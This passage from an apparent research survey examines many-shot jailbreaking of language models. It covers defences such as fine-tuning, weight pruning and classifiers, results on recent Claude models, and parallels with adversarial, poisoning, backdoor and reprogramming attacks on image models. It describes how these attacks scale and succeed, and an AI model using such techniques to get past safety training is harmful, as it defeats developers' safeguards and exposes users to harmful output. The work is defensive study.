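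Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether their fine-tuning had also damaged ordinary in-context learning. They used a task with no instructions, so the model has to work out the rule from examples. Each example shows a row of 16 ones and zeros followed by 16 words, each "even" or "odd". The fine-tuned model did as well as the original with anywhere from 1 to 64 examples.

This is evidence that the harm can be reduced separately, but it comes from a single task, and the training data contained similar number puzzles. If the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism, the model may have kept it and learned when to use it. A broader test would include translation, classification and other tasks that people often teach through examples.

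The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on a general test of conversation, compared with 7.85 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clearest decline was in long, harmless conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the judges, compared the models' answers to real users' conversations and preferred the original model 53% of the time and the fine-tuned one 22% of the time. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. The researchers think a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix this.

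The researchers also tried to mark text as the user's or the assistant's by adding vectors to the model's internal representations. This was a natural idea given the earlier finding that models come to represent unfamiliar labels like the real ones. But weak interventions had no effect on the attack, and strong ones disrupted normal use of the prompt as well as the attack. Training the model to predict the fake assistant's harmful answers inside the user's message flattened the curves very effectively, but the researchers abandoned this method because the model might have been learning to produce such answers itself.

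### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

A more drastic approach is to damage the model's ability to write harmful answers at all. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights on which this ability depends. They gave each weight W the score

W · ∂L/∂W,

where L is the NLL of harmful answers that a jailbroken copy of the model had written. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero would probably make those answers less likely. The researchers set the most negative weights to zero, a step called pruning, but spared any that also mattered for ordinary instructions. They removed at most about one weight in 100,000.

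The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers. They did about as well as before on most general tests, with the largest loss in following instructions. However, pruning also affected related harmless subjects. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on ordinary questions about financial advice rose from 2% to 70%.

Orgad and colleagues then attacked the models with up to 256 demonstrations, using all 400 HarmBench requests. They made three attempts at each request and kept the highest score. The scoring program, StrongREJECT, gives 0 for a refusal or useless answer and 1 for a specific, fully harmful one.

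| Demonstrations | Llama 8B | Llama 8B, pruned | Qwen 14B | Qwen 14B, pruned | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.001 | 0.078 | 0.006 | 0.103 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.004 | 0.144 | 0.016 | 0.143 | 0.039 |
| 8 | 0.136 | 0.078 | 0.153 | 0.015 | 0.150 | 0.044 |
| 16 | 0.218 | 0.245 | 0.171 | 0.018 | 0.150 | 0.037 |
| 32 | 0.303 | 0.282 | 0.176 | 0.015 | 0.158 | 0.036 |
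| 64 | 0.429 | 0.276 | 0.212 | 0.016 | 0.166 | 0.035 |
| 256 | 0.425 | 0.239 | 0.286 | 0.021 | 0.240 | 0.013 |

On both Qwen models, pruning nearly eliminated the effect of the demonstrations. If demonstrations could teach a model to write harmful answers from scratch, 256 of them should have restored some of the lost ability. The Qwen results therefore suggest that the attack brings out an ability the model already has.

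Pruned Llama behaved differently, with its score rising from almost nothing at 4 demonstrations to the unpruned model's level at 16, then levelling off. Either the demonstrations rebuilt part of the ability, or they reached it by a route that pruning had missed. Orgad and colleagues say only that the pruned weights are necessary for normal harmful output, not that they are the whole mechanism.

Even the low Qwen scores might reflect stronger refusals instead of a missing ability, because pruning makes models refuse more. In other tests, the researchers combined pruning with disabled refusal and still found large reductions in harmful output, but they did not report many-shot results for that combination. Pruning could also have damaged the model's ability to learn from harmful examples in particular, which would hide any teaching effect.

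Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, although some of the new answers had the right structure but little usable content. A prompt with 256 demonstrations did not restore harmful answers in the Qwen models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that demonstrations literally act as training steps.

The study also suggests that safety training does more than change a prior. Orgad and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. With refusal disabled and only a small loss of general knowledge, pruning could reduce harmful output by 38.5% in the copy from after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% in the copy from after preference training. Preference training seems to have concentrated the ability to write harmful answers in fewer weights, which made it easier to remove. However, a change in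 the prior would also have to change the network's weights, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

### Judges that mistake repetition for success

Orgad and colleagues chose StrongREJECT after finding that two common ways of scoring attacks gave misleading results for pruned models. A search for refusal phrases counts any answer without them as a success, including gibberish. Llama Guard 3 checks whether the answer contains harmful material, but not whether that material answers the request.

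The second error matters especially for many-shot attacks because the prompt already contains hundreds of harmful answers. A confused model may repeat part of one, and the classifier will record a successful attack even though the attacker has learned nothing new. Stronger defences can make this error more common if they damage the model's ability to write coherent text. Chen and colleagues used the same classifier to test an appended refusal, so some of their success rates without the defence may include repeated text. Their success rates with the defence are so low that they can include few such errors.

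### Thinking time and separate classifiers

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which gives them a chance to recognize an attack. Cisco (2026) found that turning reasoning on reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by about 45 percentage points in an otherwise identical test. The model usually writes its own replies in multi-turn attacks, so the result may not apply to many-shot prompts, where the attacker writes all of them.

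There is some reason to expect that it would. The model reasons after the last demonstration, which is where a warning or refusal works best. A reasoning model also pays less attention to the original input as it writes more, which might weaken the harmful demonstrations but might equally weaken any safety instructions in the prompt. A direct test would vary both the number of demonstrations and the amount of reasoning, to see whether more reasoning lowers the curve or flattens it.

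Companies also run classifiers alongside the main model. Anthropic uses them with Claude Fable 5 to detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. A classifier that checks only the model's answer has an advantage against many-shot jailbreaking because it never receives the demonstrations. One that checks the prompt would have hundreds of harmful exchanges to detect, with no harmless text to obscure them.

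However, the protection depends on the subject. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable's additional safeguards cover high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and the company accepts that they will block some harmless requests. They are not designed to stop a prompt that teaches a model to insult people, so the model's own training would have to prevent that.

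### Evidence on newer models

The 61% success rate was for Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that, on one evaluation taken from the 2024 research, the model complied with requests for harmful advice about 25% of the time under many-shot prompts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3 had almost exactly the same rate. The card's description of the test does not give the number of demonstrations, so the fall from 61% to 25% can't be read as a measure of progress. The similar rates across the three models suggest that several rounds of new training had not solved the problem by then. Anthropic called the vulnerability concerning, but added that its protections against the most serious misuse also rely on safeguards outside the model.

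The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has headings for harmful requests in single messages and in longer conversations, but none for many-shot attacks. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. The card reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations. Safety instructions in the Claude.ai system prompt improved both results. Neither test measures how the model responds when an attacker supplies a hundred compliant answers before the request.

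Outside researchers have tested recent models against other attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks, though more got through than the overall averages suggested. These results are encouraging, but resistance to other attacks is a poor guide to resistance to many-shot jailbreaking. Claude 2.0, for example, had resisted nearly all the earlier attacks on HarmBench but did not resist many-shot jailbreaking.

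The attack had not disappeared by 2026. In studies described earlier, it still had some success on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old, and on a group of multimodal models including GPT-5.4. None of these studies measured its success rate on the models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in the autumn of 2026.

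## Scaling of attacks with the attacker's budget in image models

Researchers first described adversarial examples for image classifiers in 2013, about a decade before many-shot jailbreaking. An ordinary classifier takes one picture of a fixed size, so an attacker cannot add demonstrations. The attacker's budget can instead vary with how many of the picture's values they control, how large a picture the classifier takes, or how many attempts they make. Researchers have proposed a scaling rule for each, and on a graph these rules look much like the power law for demonstrations.

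### Control over part of a picture

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or d = 150,528 values in all. A classifier treats the picture as a point in d-dimensional space and divides that space into regions, one for each label. The surface between two regions is a decision boundary. An attacker who can change every value will take the shortest path, of length r, to the nearest boundary.

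Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, asked how much farther an attacker with only partial control must go. Their attacker can add m random patterns to the picture in any amounts, which confines the change to a random m-dimensional subspace. The smallest successful change then has a length of about

r·√(d/m).

With one random pattern, the change must be about 388 times as long as r. The factor falls to 39 with 100 patterns and to 10 with 1,505 patterns, or 1% of the dimensions. Random noise therefore rarely fools a classifier, even one that a well-chosen change fools easily. But an attacker needs little control, because a change ten times as long as r may still be too faint to see.

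This follows from geometry if the boundary is flat, so that the shortest path to it runs at right angles. An attacker who can't move in that direction has to approach at an angle. If the best available direction is 60 degrees off, each step brings the picture only half a step closer, and the path is twice as long. In a space of d dimensions, the projection of any fixed vector onto a random m-dimensional subspace has, on average, m/d of the vector's squared length. Each step in the subspace's best direction therefore brings the picture √(m/d) of a step closer, and the path is √(d/m) times as long.

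Real boundaries curve, and the rule holds for them only if they curve very little. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary at its tightest bend. For m = 100, their theorem requires this radius to be at least 7,500 times r. The requirement gets stricter as m shrinks, because the attacker travels farther and the boundary has more room to bend over that distance.

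They tested the rule on four networks, including two that classify ordinary photographs, with 1,000 pictures each. When the attacker controlled between 1% and 25% of the dimensions, the measured change was on average 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted one. This close fit suggests that the boundaries are nearly flat near real pictures. The figures for 1 and 100 patterns lie outside the tested range. The figure for a single pattern is only a rough guide because, even with a perfectly flat boundary, half of all random patterns would need a factor above 575, and a tenth would need one above 3,000.

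The rule is a power law in m with an exponent of 1/2, so on log-log axes it is a straight line, whose height depends on r and d. A defence that pushes the boundary away from the picture raises the line without changing its slope, as safety training did to the curves for harmful demonstrations. The slope is 1/2 for every classifier with nearly flat boundaries because of the geometry, whereas the slopes for demonstrations vary with the model and the task.

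### Larger pictures

Fawzi and colleagues compare attackers who control different shares of the same picture. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) instead give the attacker control of the whole picture and vary its size. They conclude in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that vulnerability grows with the square root of the input dimension, d.

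Suppose the attacker may change each of an image's d values by at most ε. The attacker can push each value in whichever direction raises the classifier's error, so for small changes the error rises by about ε times the sum of the sizes of the classifier's sensitivities to the individual values. Developers usually initialize a network with random weights of typical size 1/√d, so that its signals do not grow with the number of inputs. The sum is then proportional to d·(1/√d) = √d. Going from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies d by 64 and the increase in error by 8. The effect of random noise does not grow with d, because the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel.

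The theorem covers networks with random starting weights. To test whether the rule holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged images from 32 pixels per side to as many as 256 by copying pixels, and trained a separate network for each size. Sensitivity still grew with √d after ordinary training. Adversarial training slowed and eventually stopped this growth, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

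Later results also indicate that the effect depends on training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports that adversarially trained classifiers were most robust on pictures of 256 or 288 pixels per side, larger than their training pictures, when the limit on how much an attack could change each value stayed the same. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) ties vulnerability to the gap between the number of values in a picture and the much smaller number of ways real pictures vary.

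In the broadest test, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues shrank the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels per side, and trained 192 networks on vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated images. For each network, they found the average squared change per value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. Larger pictures were easier to attack, but no single exponent describes the results. If the square-root rule held exactly, the change needed would fall 39-fold between the smallest and largest sizes. For the most robust network at each size, it fell about 6-fold on food, 15-fold on seeds and 23-fold on AI-generated images. Among undefended networks on food and AI-generated images, the fall ranged from about 7-fold to 130-fold.

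The cause is also uncertain. One group of theorems assumes that the pictures in each class spread smoothly over the whole space, which would put nearly all of them close to a boundary when d is large. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that the volume each class occupies in fact shrinks exponentially as pictures get larger. With realistic numbers, the theorems' lower bound on the probability of a successful attack is then negative, and so uninformative. The researchers leave open whether the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

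### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also submit many random variations of one request and needs only one to work. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Hughes and colleagues reported in 2024 that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts for text, image and audio inputs. They attacked language models, some of which also accept images or audio, rather than image classifiers.

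This is the averaging effect mentioned earlier, in which exponential curves for single requests combine into a power law. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Data on 159 HarmBench requests confirmed this curve for individual requests.

The average falls more slowly because the hardest requests make up a growing share of the remaining failures. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. A request with p = 0.5 has only a 0.2% chance of failing all 9 attempts, so nearly all the remaining failures come from requests with a very small p. In general, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of requests near p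 = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). The results for Llama 3 8B fit this explanation. Its failures fell faster than any power law, and its data contained no tail of nearly impossible requests. Every request eventually succeeded within the allowed number of attempts.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, agrees that the curve comes from the spread of difficulty across requests but disputes that it is a power law. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve, so extremely hard requests are too rare to keep the exponent fixed, and the slope slowly steepens with more attempts. In the experiments, the slope rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

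Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 attempts per request and used it to predict failure rates for up to 10,000 attempts. On two Qwen 2.5 models, the predictions were within about 25% of the measured rates. Power-law predictions were off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on how the answers were judged.

Another 2026 study had reported that the power law eventually becomes an exponential. Biroli attributes the change to the size of the test set. With only 400 requests, the hardest one eventually accounts for almost all the remaining failures, and its curve is exponential.

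This is good evidence against a fixed exponent in the models tested, which had 3 to 9 billion parameters. It doesn't establish whether the same is true for images and audio, because Biroli's experiments used only text requests, mostly with random noise added to the model's internal vectors. The success rates are also unreliable, because when people checked a sample, they considered only 14% of the answers flagged by the main automated judge to be harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter one. But the slope steepened under both judges.

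Repeated attempts resemble many-shot jailbreaking only loosely, despite the shared vocabulary. Anil and colleagues average the negative logarithms of the probabilities, while the studies of repeated attempts take the negative logarithm of an average, which gives very hard requests much less weight. More importantly, the model starts afresh on every repeated attempt, so its probability of complying on each one, p, stays the same, whereas added demonstrations raise that probability.

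### From pixels to activations

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) is the closest link between the two fields. It treats a language model as a classifier whose labels are all the possible continuations of a text. The attacker changes the activations, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, for the first *a* tokens of the prompt, and tries to make the model produce an exact sequence of *t* random tokens. Activations are continuous, like pixel values, so the attacker can use the same optimisation methods as in attacks on images.

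The longest sequence the attacker could dictate half the time was proportional to the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controlled:

t_max = κ·a.

If the attacker could change only a fraction of each vector's entries, t_max shrank in proportion. In the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, controlling one token's vector let the attacker dictate between 24 and 128 output tokens. That is one output token for every 15 to 24 vector entries, although the models differed fortyfold in size.

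Fort argues that an attack becomes easy when the attacker controls many more bits of input than the output contains. An image classifier's choice among 1,000 labels contains about 10 bits, while the attacker controls 150,528 pixel values. To test this on text, Fort replaced actual tokens in the input to the smallest Pythia model and needed about eight of them to control one output token. A token carries about 16 bits, compared with 8,192 for its vector. Per bit, the attacks on tokens and on vectors differed in strength by a factor of only 2.6.

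Fort put no limit on the size of the changes, so the law describes how much output an attacker can dictate, not how small a change can be. The models were small, had no training to refuse requests, and produced random text. If the rate for token replacement carried over to larger models, dictating a 300-token answer word for word would take about 2,400 optimised tokens, the length of seven typical demonstrations. Many-shot jailbreaking uses far more text, but nobody has to optimise it, and any harmful wording will do.

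### Demonstrations compared with perturbations

The table sets the image and activation results beside the power law for demonstrations.

| What the attacker has more of | What researchers measure | Reported relation | What sets the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled dimensions, m | Length of the smallest successful change | m^(−1/2) | Geometry of a nearly flat boundary |
| Picture values, d | Change needed per value | d^(−1/2) before training | Size of the starting weights |
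| Attempts, k | −log of the average success rate | k^(−b), disputed | Share of very hard requests |
| Controlled activations | Output tokens dictated | Proportional | Not a falling curve |
| Demonstrations, n | Average NLL of a harmful answer | n^(−α) + K | Disputed; varies with model and task |

The first three relations have the same shape as the last, a straight line on log-log axes, but they involve different quantities and their slopes have different causes. The shared shape is therefore no evidence that attacks on images and many-shot prompts work the same way.

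Another difference is that image attacks must keep changes to a picture within a small perturbation budget, whereas many-shot jailbreaking is limited mainly by the context window. Fu and colleagues applied the image limit to prompts by keeping each altered example within a small distance of its original, but real demonstrations have no harmless original from which to measure that distance.

A growing prompt also doesn't correspond to either kind of dimension. In a plain many-shot attack, the attacker writes nearly the whole prompt even when it is short, so the controlled share m/d stays close to one and the subspace rule predicts no gain from adding text. The rule for larger pictures compares separate networks built for different picture sizes, whereas a language model processes short and long prompts with the same weights.

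Attacks on images depend on optimisation, because pixel changes add up to a large effect only when the attacker matches each one to the network's sensitivities. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* notes that optimisation is harder with text, because tokens are discrete and cannot change by small amounts. Demonstrations need no such matching, since their effects add up because they all show the same behaviour, which a person can recognise as easily as the model can. Both attacks combine many weak influences in one direction, but so does almost anything that grows by addition.

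Crossing a boundary and learning a pattern are less distinct than they sound. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, compliance becomes likely when the log-odds pass zero, which is a kind of boundary. Chen and colleagues also saw a harmful request drift into the region of a model's internal representations that harmless requests occupy. But demonstrations can teach a model an unfamiliar rule, such as switched labels for financial news, whereas an adversarial change to a picture need not contain any information about the task. The effect of varied demonstrations also carries over to new subjects, as a learned pattern would.

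Recent papers that directly compare the fields use definitions or the number of possible inputs. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) likens universal perturbations, single changes that cause errors on many pictures, to universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests. The parallel fits many-shot jailbreaking fairly well, since an attacker can place the same varied set of demonstrations before different requests. But it covers only how widely one attack works, not how its strength grows.

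*Bleeding Pathways* (2025) argues that image models and language models are both vulnerable because no training could cover every possible input. The input spaces are of similar scale, with about 10^362,000 possible pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and about 10^329,000 possible prompts of 70,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. This may explain why both kinds of model have gaps in their training, but it doesn't explain why harmful demonstrations would work better than random text of the same length, or give an exponent for how attacks scale with the attacker's budget.

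None of these results is a scaling law for image models in the number of shots, n. An ordinary classifier's input has no place for examples of how to behave, so its attacker has no equivalent of n. A closer counterpart would need an image model that takes labelled examples along with the picture to classify.

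## Image models that learn from examples at test time

Few-shot image classifiers can learn new classes at test time, while ordinary classifiers learn all their labels in training. A few-shot classifier takes a small collection of labelled pictures, the support set, as part of its input and uses it to label new pictures, called queries. A user who collects support pictures from the internet may pick up some that an attacker has altered. Researchers call this support-set poisoning.

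### A class average with one altered picture

One common design, the prototypical network or ProtoNet, uses a pretrained network to turn each picture into a list of numbers called features. It averages the features of the support pictures in each class and gives a query the label of the class with the nearest average.

Suppose the features of each picture are a single number. Five cat pictures have the values 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, which average 2. Five dog pictures have the values 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9, which average 8. A new cat picture with the value 4 is 2 away from the cat average and 4 away from the dog average, so the classifier labels it a cat.

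An attacker alters the third cat picture so that its value drops by 15, from 2 to −13. The cat average drops by a fifth of that, from 2 to −1. The new picture is now 5 away from the cat average but still 4 away from the dog average, so the classifier labels it a dog.

In general, if the attacker changes the values of T of a class's K pictures by D in the same direction, the average moves by

T·D/K.

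The label in the example changes when the cat average moves by more than 2. With five cat pictures, a single altered picture must move by more than 10, but if all five are altered, each needs to move by just over 2. With 50 cat pictures, a single altered one must move by more than 100. The attacker's influence therefore depends on the share of altered pictures, T/K, not just their number. This matches Anwar and colleagues' result for altered examples in regression prompts.

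In *FCert*, Wang, Zou and Jia (2024) propose a defence that limits the influence of extreme values. Their classifier measures the distance from the query to every support picture in a class, discards the K′ largest and K′ smallest distances, and averages the rest. If K′ is 1 in the example above, the attack raises the cat distance only from 2 to 2.33, well below the dog distance of 4. For each query, they prove how many altered pictures the classifier can tolerate without changing its label, however the attacker alters them. This number can't exceed K′, which must be less than half of K, so a class with five pictures can tolerate two at most. The defence needs most of the examples to be clean, but every demonstration in a plain many-shot prompt is harmful.

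### Experiments on poisoned support sets

In *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) attacked Simple CNAPs, a nearest-average classifier whose feature network adjusts to each support set. They altered 20% of the support images in every class, changing no pixel value by more than 5% of its range, and left the labels correct.

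They compared two ways of choosing the changes. In the joint attack, they optimised all the altered pictures together, using the model's internals, to spoil what it learned from the support set. In the simpler "swap" attack, they made ordinary adversarial examples, each meant to fool the finished classifier on its own, and put them in the support set. The table shows accuracy on queries the attacker had not used.

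| Pictures | No attack | Swap attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 52.2% | 42.8% | 14.8% |
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 65.3% | 7.2% |
| Birds | 71.4% | 50.6% | 8.9% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 78.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 53.5% | 25.0% | 7.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90.3% | 85.8% | 68.9% |

Both attacks altered the same share of pictures, so the difference in damage comes from how the researchers chose the changes. Many-shot demonstrations don't need to be tuned this way.

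In one experiment on CIFAR-100, with a looser limit on pixel changes, Oldewage and colleagues altered either half or all of the pictures in the support set. On the model for which they had optimised the attack, accuracy fell from about 54% to between 3% and 4% in both cases. On a model with a different feature network, accuracy fell from 39.1% to 10.2% when they altered every picture, but only from 40.1% to 28.9% when they altered half. This suggests that the share of altered pictures matters more when the attack is poorly matched to the model. They did not plot accuracy against the number of altered pictures, and two shares are too few to fit a curve.

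When half the support set was altered, the joint attack did no better than the swap attack on the new model. Many-shot prompts appear to transfer more easily, since similar personality questions worked on all five models in the 2024 experiments. Adversarial training has also had some success as a defense for few-shot classifiers. *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning* (2021), an earlier workshop paper on the same attack, reports that it significantly improves robustness.

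### Attack success and the number of shots

A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen label whenever a picture contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. In *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) slightly changed every picture in the support set so that the model would associate the trigger with the chosen label. They also varied the number of pictures.

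The tasks had five classes and five support pictures per class, so guessing would give the chosen label 20% of the time. The attack succeeded on 89.1% of pictures with Baseline++, a classifier that trains a new final layer on the support set. It succeeded on 81.2% with MAML, which also trains on the support set, and on 60.1% with ProtoNet, which does no such training. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2 to 8 percentage points.

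Liu and colleagues then repeated the attack with 1 to 30 pictures per class. The success rate was 77.1% with one picture per class, rose as they added more, and levelled off above 15. As in a many-shot attack, the share of altered examples stayed at 100% as their number grew. But this test appears to have used Baseline++, which changes some of its weights, so the curve describes fine-tuning more than in-context learning. The curve also plots success rates and starts at 77%, which leaves little room to distinguish a power law from other shapes.

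### Models that copy a task from example pictures

Visual in-context learners, such as Painter and SegGPT, resemble language models more closely because they learn a task from examples without changing their weights. The user supplies an example pair, such as a photograph and a copy with each person coloured in, followed by a new photograph. The model then produces a coloured version of the new photograph. The colours have no fixed meaning, so the example pair has to show both which objects to mark and how to mark them.

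Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024), in *Context is the Key*, describe how such a model is trained. Developers arrange two photographs and their outputs in a grid, hide random patches of the outputs, and train the model to fill them in, much as a language model can be trained to fill in missing words. At test time, the whole output for the new photograph is blank, and the model fills it in.

In *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (November 2026), Hu, Ibrahim and colleagues attacked Painter, SegGPT and two related models that work with pictures of text. They altered only the new photograph, not the example pairs. One attack makes objects fade into the background of the output. The other gives separate objects the same colour, so that software cannot tell them apart. The attacker sees only the model's outputs and needs about 39,000 runs of the model to optimise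 one photograph.

The attacker also does not know which example pair the victim will use. On SegGPT, a photograph optimised with a randomly chosen pair did little damage when tested with other pairs, and the model still marked 92% of the foreground. Optimising with a pair closely matched to the query reduced this to 16%. The choice of example pair therefore strongly affects whether an attack transfers to other pairs, even when the examples contain nothing misleading.

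A direct counterpart of many-shot jailbreaking would leave the photograph unchanged and fill the prompt with misleading example pairs. Hu and colleagues' attack does not do this, so it cannot show how the effect would grow with the number of pairs.

### Altered training data

Attackers can also poison the training set by altering the examples on which developers train a model. Abad and colleagues planted a backdoor in visual in-context learners this way, altering as few as 121 of 191,000 samples, or 0.06%. One version degraded performance on a single chosen task by up to 89.90% when the new picture contained the trigger, and left other tasks working. A second version also affected tasks that were not in the training data.

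Better examples in the prompt did little to counteract the backdoor in the model's weights. When Abad and colleagues searched for an example pair that would resist it, the degradation fell only from 67.27% to 65.90%. Fine-tuning helped more, but at best reduced the degradation from 89.90% to 73.46%. In many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, the examples in the prompt do overcome the model's safety training.

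The two attacks also need different kinds of access. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) notes that a poisoning attacker needs access to the training data. The altered model can then affect everyone who uses it, whereas a many-shot prompt affects only one conversation.

The boundary between misleading prompts and poisoned training data is less clear for few-shot classifiers. ProtoNet keeps its weights fixed at test time and only computes averages from the support set, so a poisoned support set resembles a misleading prompt. Baseline++ trains on the support set, which makes those same images a small poisoned training set.

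### Adversarial reprogramming

An attacker can make an image network perform a different task without changing its weights or showing it any examples. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein demonstrated this in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018) on six networks trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They placed a small picture in the centre of a large patterned frame and optimised the pattern for a new task. They used the same frame for every small picture.

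In the first task, the network had to count the white squares in the small picture, which showed between one and ten. The researchers assigned the network's first ten labels to the numbers one to ten, so "ostrich" meant ten squares. The reprogrammed networks counted correctly 97.6% to 99.99% of the time. With other frames, they recognised 95.0% to 97.5% of handwritten digits and 58.6% to 69.1% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

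Reprogramming requires a network in which the frame can change how the rest of the picture is processed. In a purely linear model with picture x and frame p, the output is

v_x·x + v_p·p,

where v_x and v_p are fixed weights. The frame adds the same amount to the output whatever the picture shows. It can therefore push the model toward one answer, but it can't make the model process the picture differently. Deep networks are nonlinear, so they do not have this limit. Linear attention does not have it either, despite its name, because it multiplies each example in the prompt by the query.

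The results give little reason to think that reprogramming recovers a hidden ability. ImageNet training does not teach a network to count squares. The networks also did about as well on digits whose pixels the researchers had shuffled, getting 96.8% to 97.2% correct, although the shuffled images no longer looked like digits or like anything in the training data.

Training seems to matter. When Elsayed and colleagues tried to reprogram six networks with random weights to recognise digits, five reached only 10% to 45% accuracy. The sixth reached 93%, though, and *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) mentions poorly scaled random weights as a possible reason for the failures. Adversarial training offered almost no protection. One network trained that way could still be reprogrammed to recognise 97.5% of the digits, the same as its ordinary counterpart.

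### Honest examples and optimised changes

The table compares these attacks with many-shot jailbreaking.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Effect of a larger number | Does it recover a suppressed ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support-set poisoning | Optimised changes to correctly labelled pictures | Compared at two shares only | No, it causes errors |
| Support-set backdoor | Optimised changes to every support picture | Success rises, then levels off above 15 per class | No, it adds a response to a trigger |
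| Attack on a visual in-context learner | Optimised changes to the query | No misleading examples to count | No, it spoils the output |
| Training-set poisoning | Triggers and false outputs in training data | As few as 121 samples are enough | No, it adds a response to a trigger |
| Adversarial reprogramming | One optimised frame | No examples to count | No, it produces a new task |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Readable instances of the unwanted behaviour | NLL falls roughly as a power law | Probably |

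The last column differs partly because nobody had trained these image models to withhold anything. An image model would need some equivalent of safety training before researchers could test whether examples undo it.

### Many-shot prompts with images and text

Models that accept both images and text can take hundreds of image examples in one prompt. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Jiang, Irvin and colleagues, 2024) tested this on harmless tasks with up to nearly 2,000 examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved on almost all of the 14 datasets. Its accuracy rose from 33.3% with no examples to 56.5% at identifying skin diseases, and from 36.2% to 74.2% at classifying land use from satellite images.

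On nine of the ten classification datasets, Gemini's scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples. This resembles the power law for language models but is a different relation, because it concerns accuracy rather than NLL. A power law and a logarithmic trend are also hard to tell apart over a limited range, because n^(−α) is close to 1 − α·log n when α·log n is small.

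The pattern did not hold for every model. GPT-4o's accuracy often fell sharply with the first examples before it recovered. Two open models, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, did not benefit from examples. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

*What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024) comes closer to measuring the effect of misleading images. In one condition, the examples given to IDEFICS 9B, an open model, contained random images instead of matching ones. The table shows the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100.

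| Examples in the prompt | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images | 47.70% | 49.03% | 49.68% | 51.23% |
| No images | 36.03% | 37.84% | 39.21% | 40.57% |
| Random images | 20.05% | 11.67% | 6.65% | 4.79% |

These random images were not optimised against the model, yet accuracy fell further as more were added. Three successive doublings of the number of images cut accuracy by 42%, 43% and 28%. A power law with no floor would give the same percentage drop each time, so the first two drops fit one but the third does not. This is weak evidence at most, because it rests on only four accuracy measurements.

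Other datasets gave different curves. With random images, the model's score for describing photographs fell until there were 16 examples and then rose slightly, while its score on OK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures, rose from 38.5 to 41.5. One possible reason is that the model could learn the style of an answer from the text alone. Unlike demonstrations of compliance, mismatched pairs also teach no consistent behaviour, and they may only teach the model that the labels are unrelated to the pictures.

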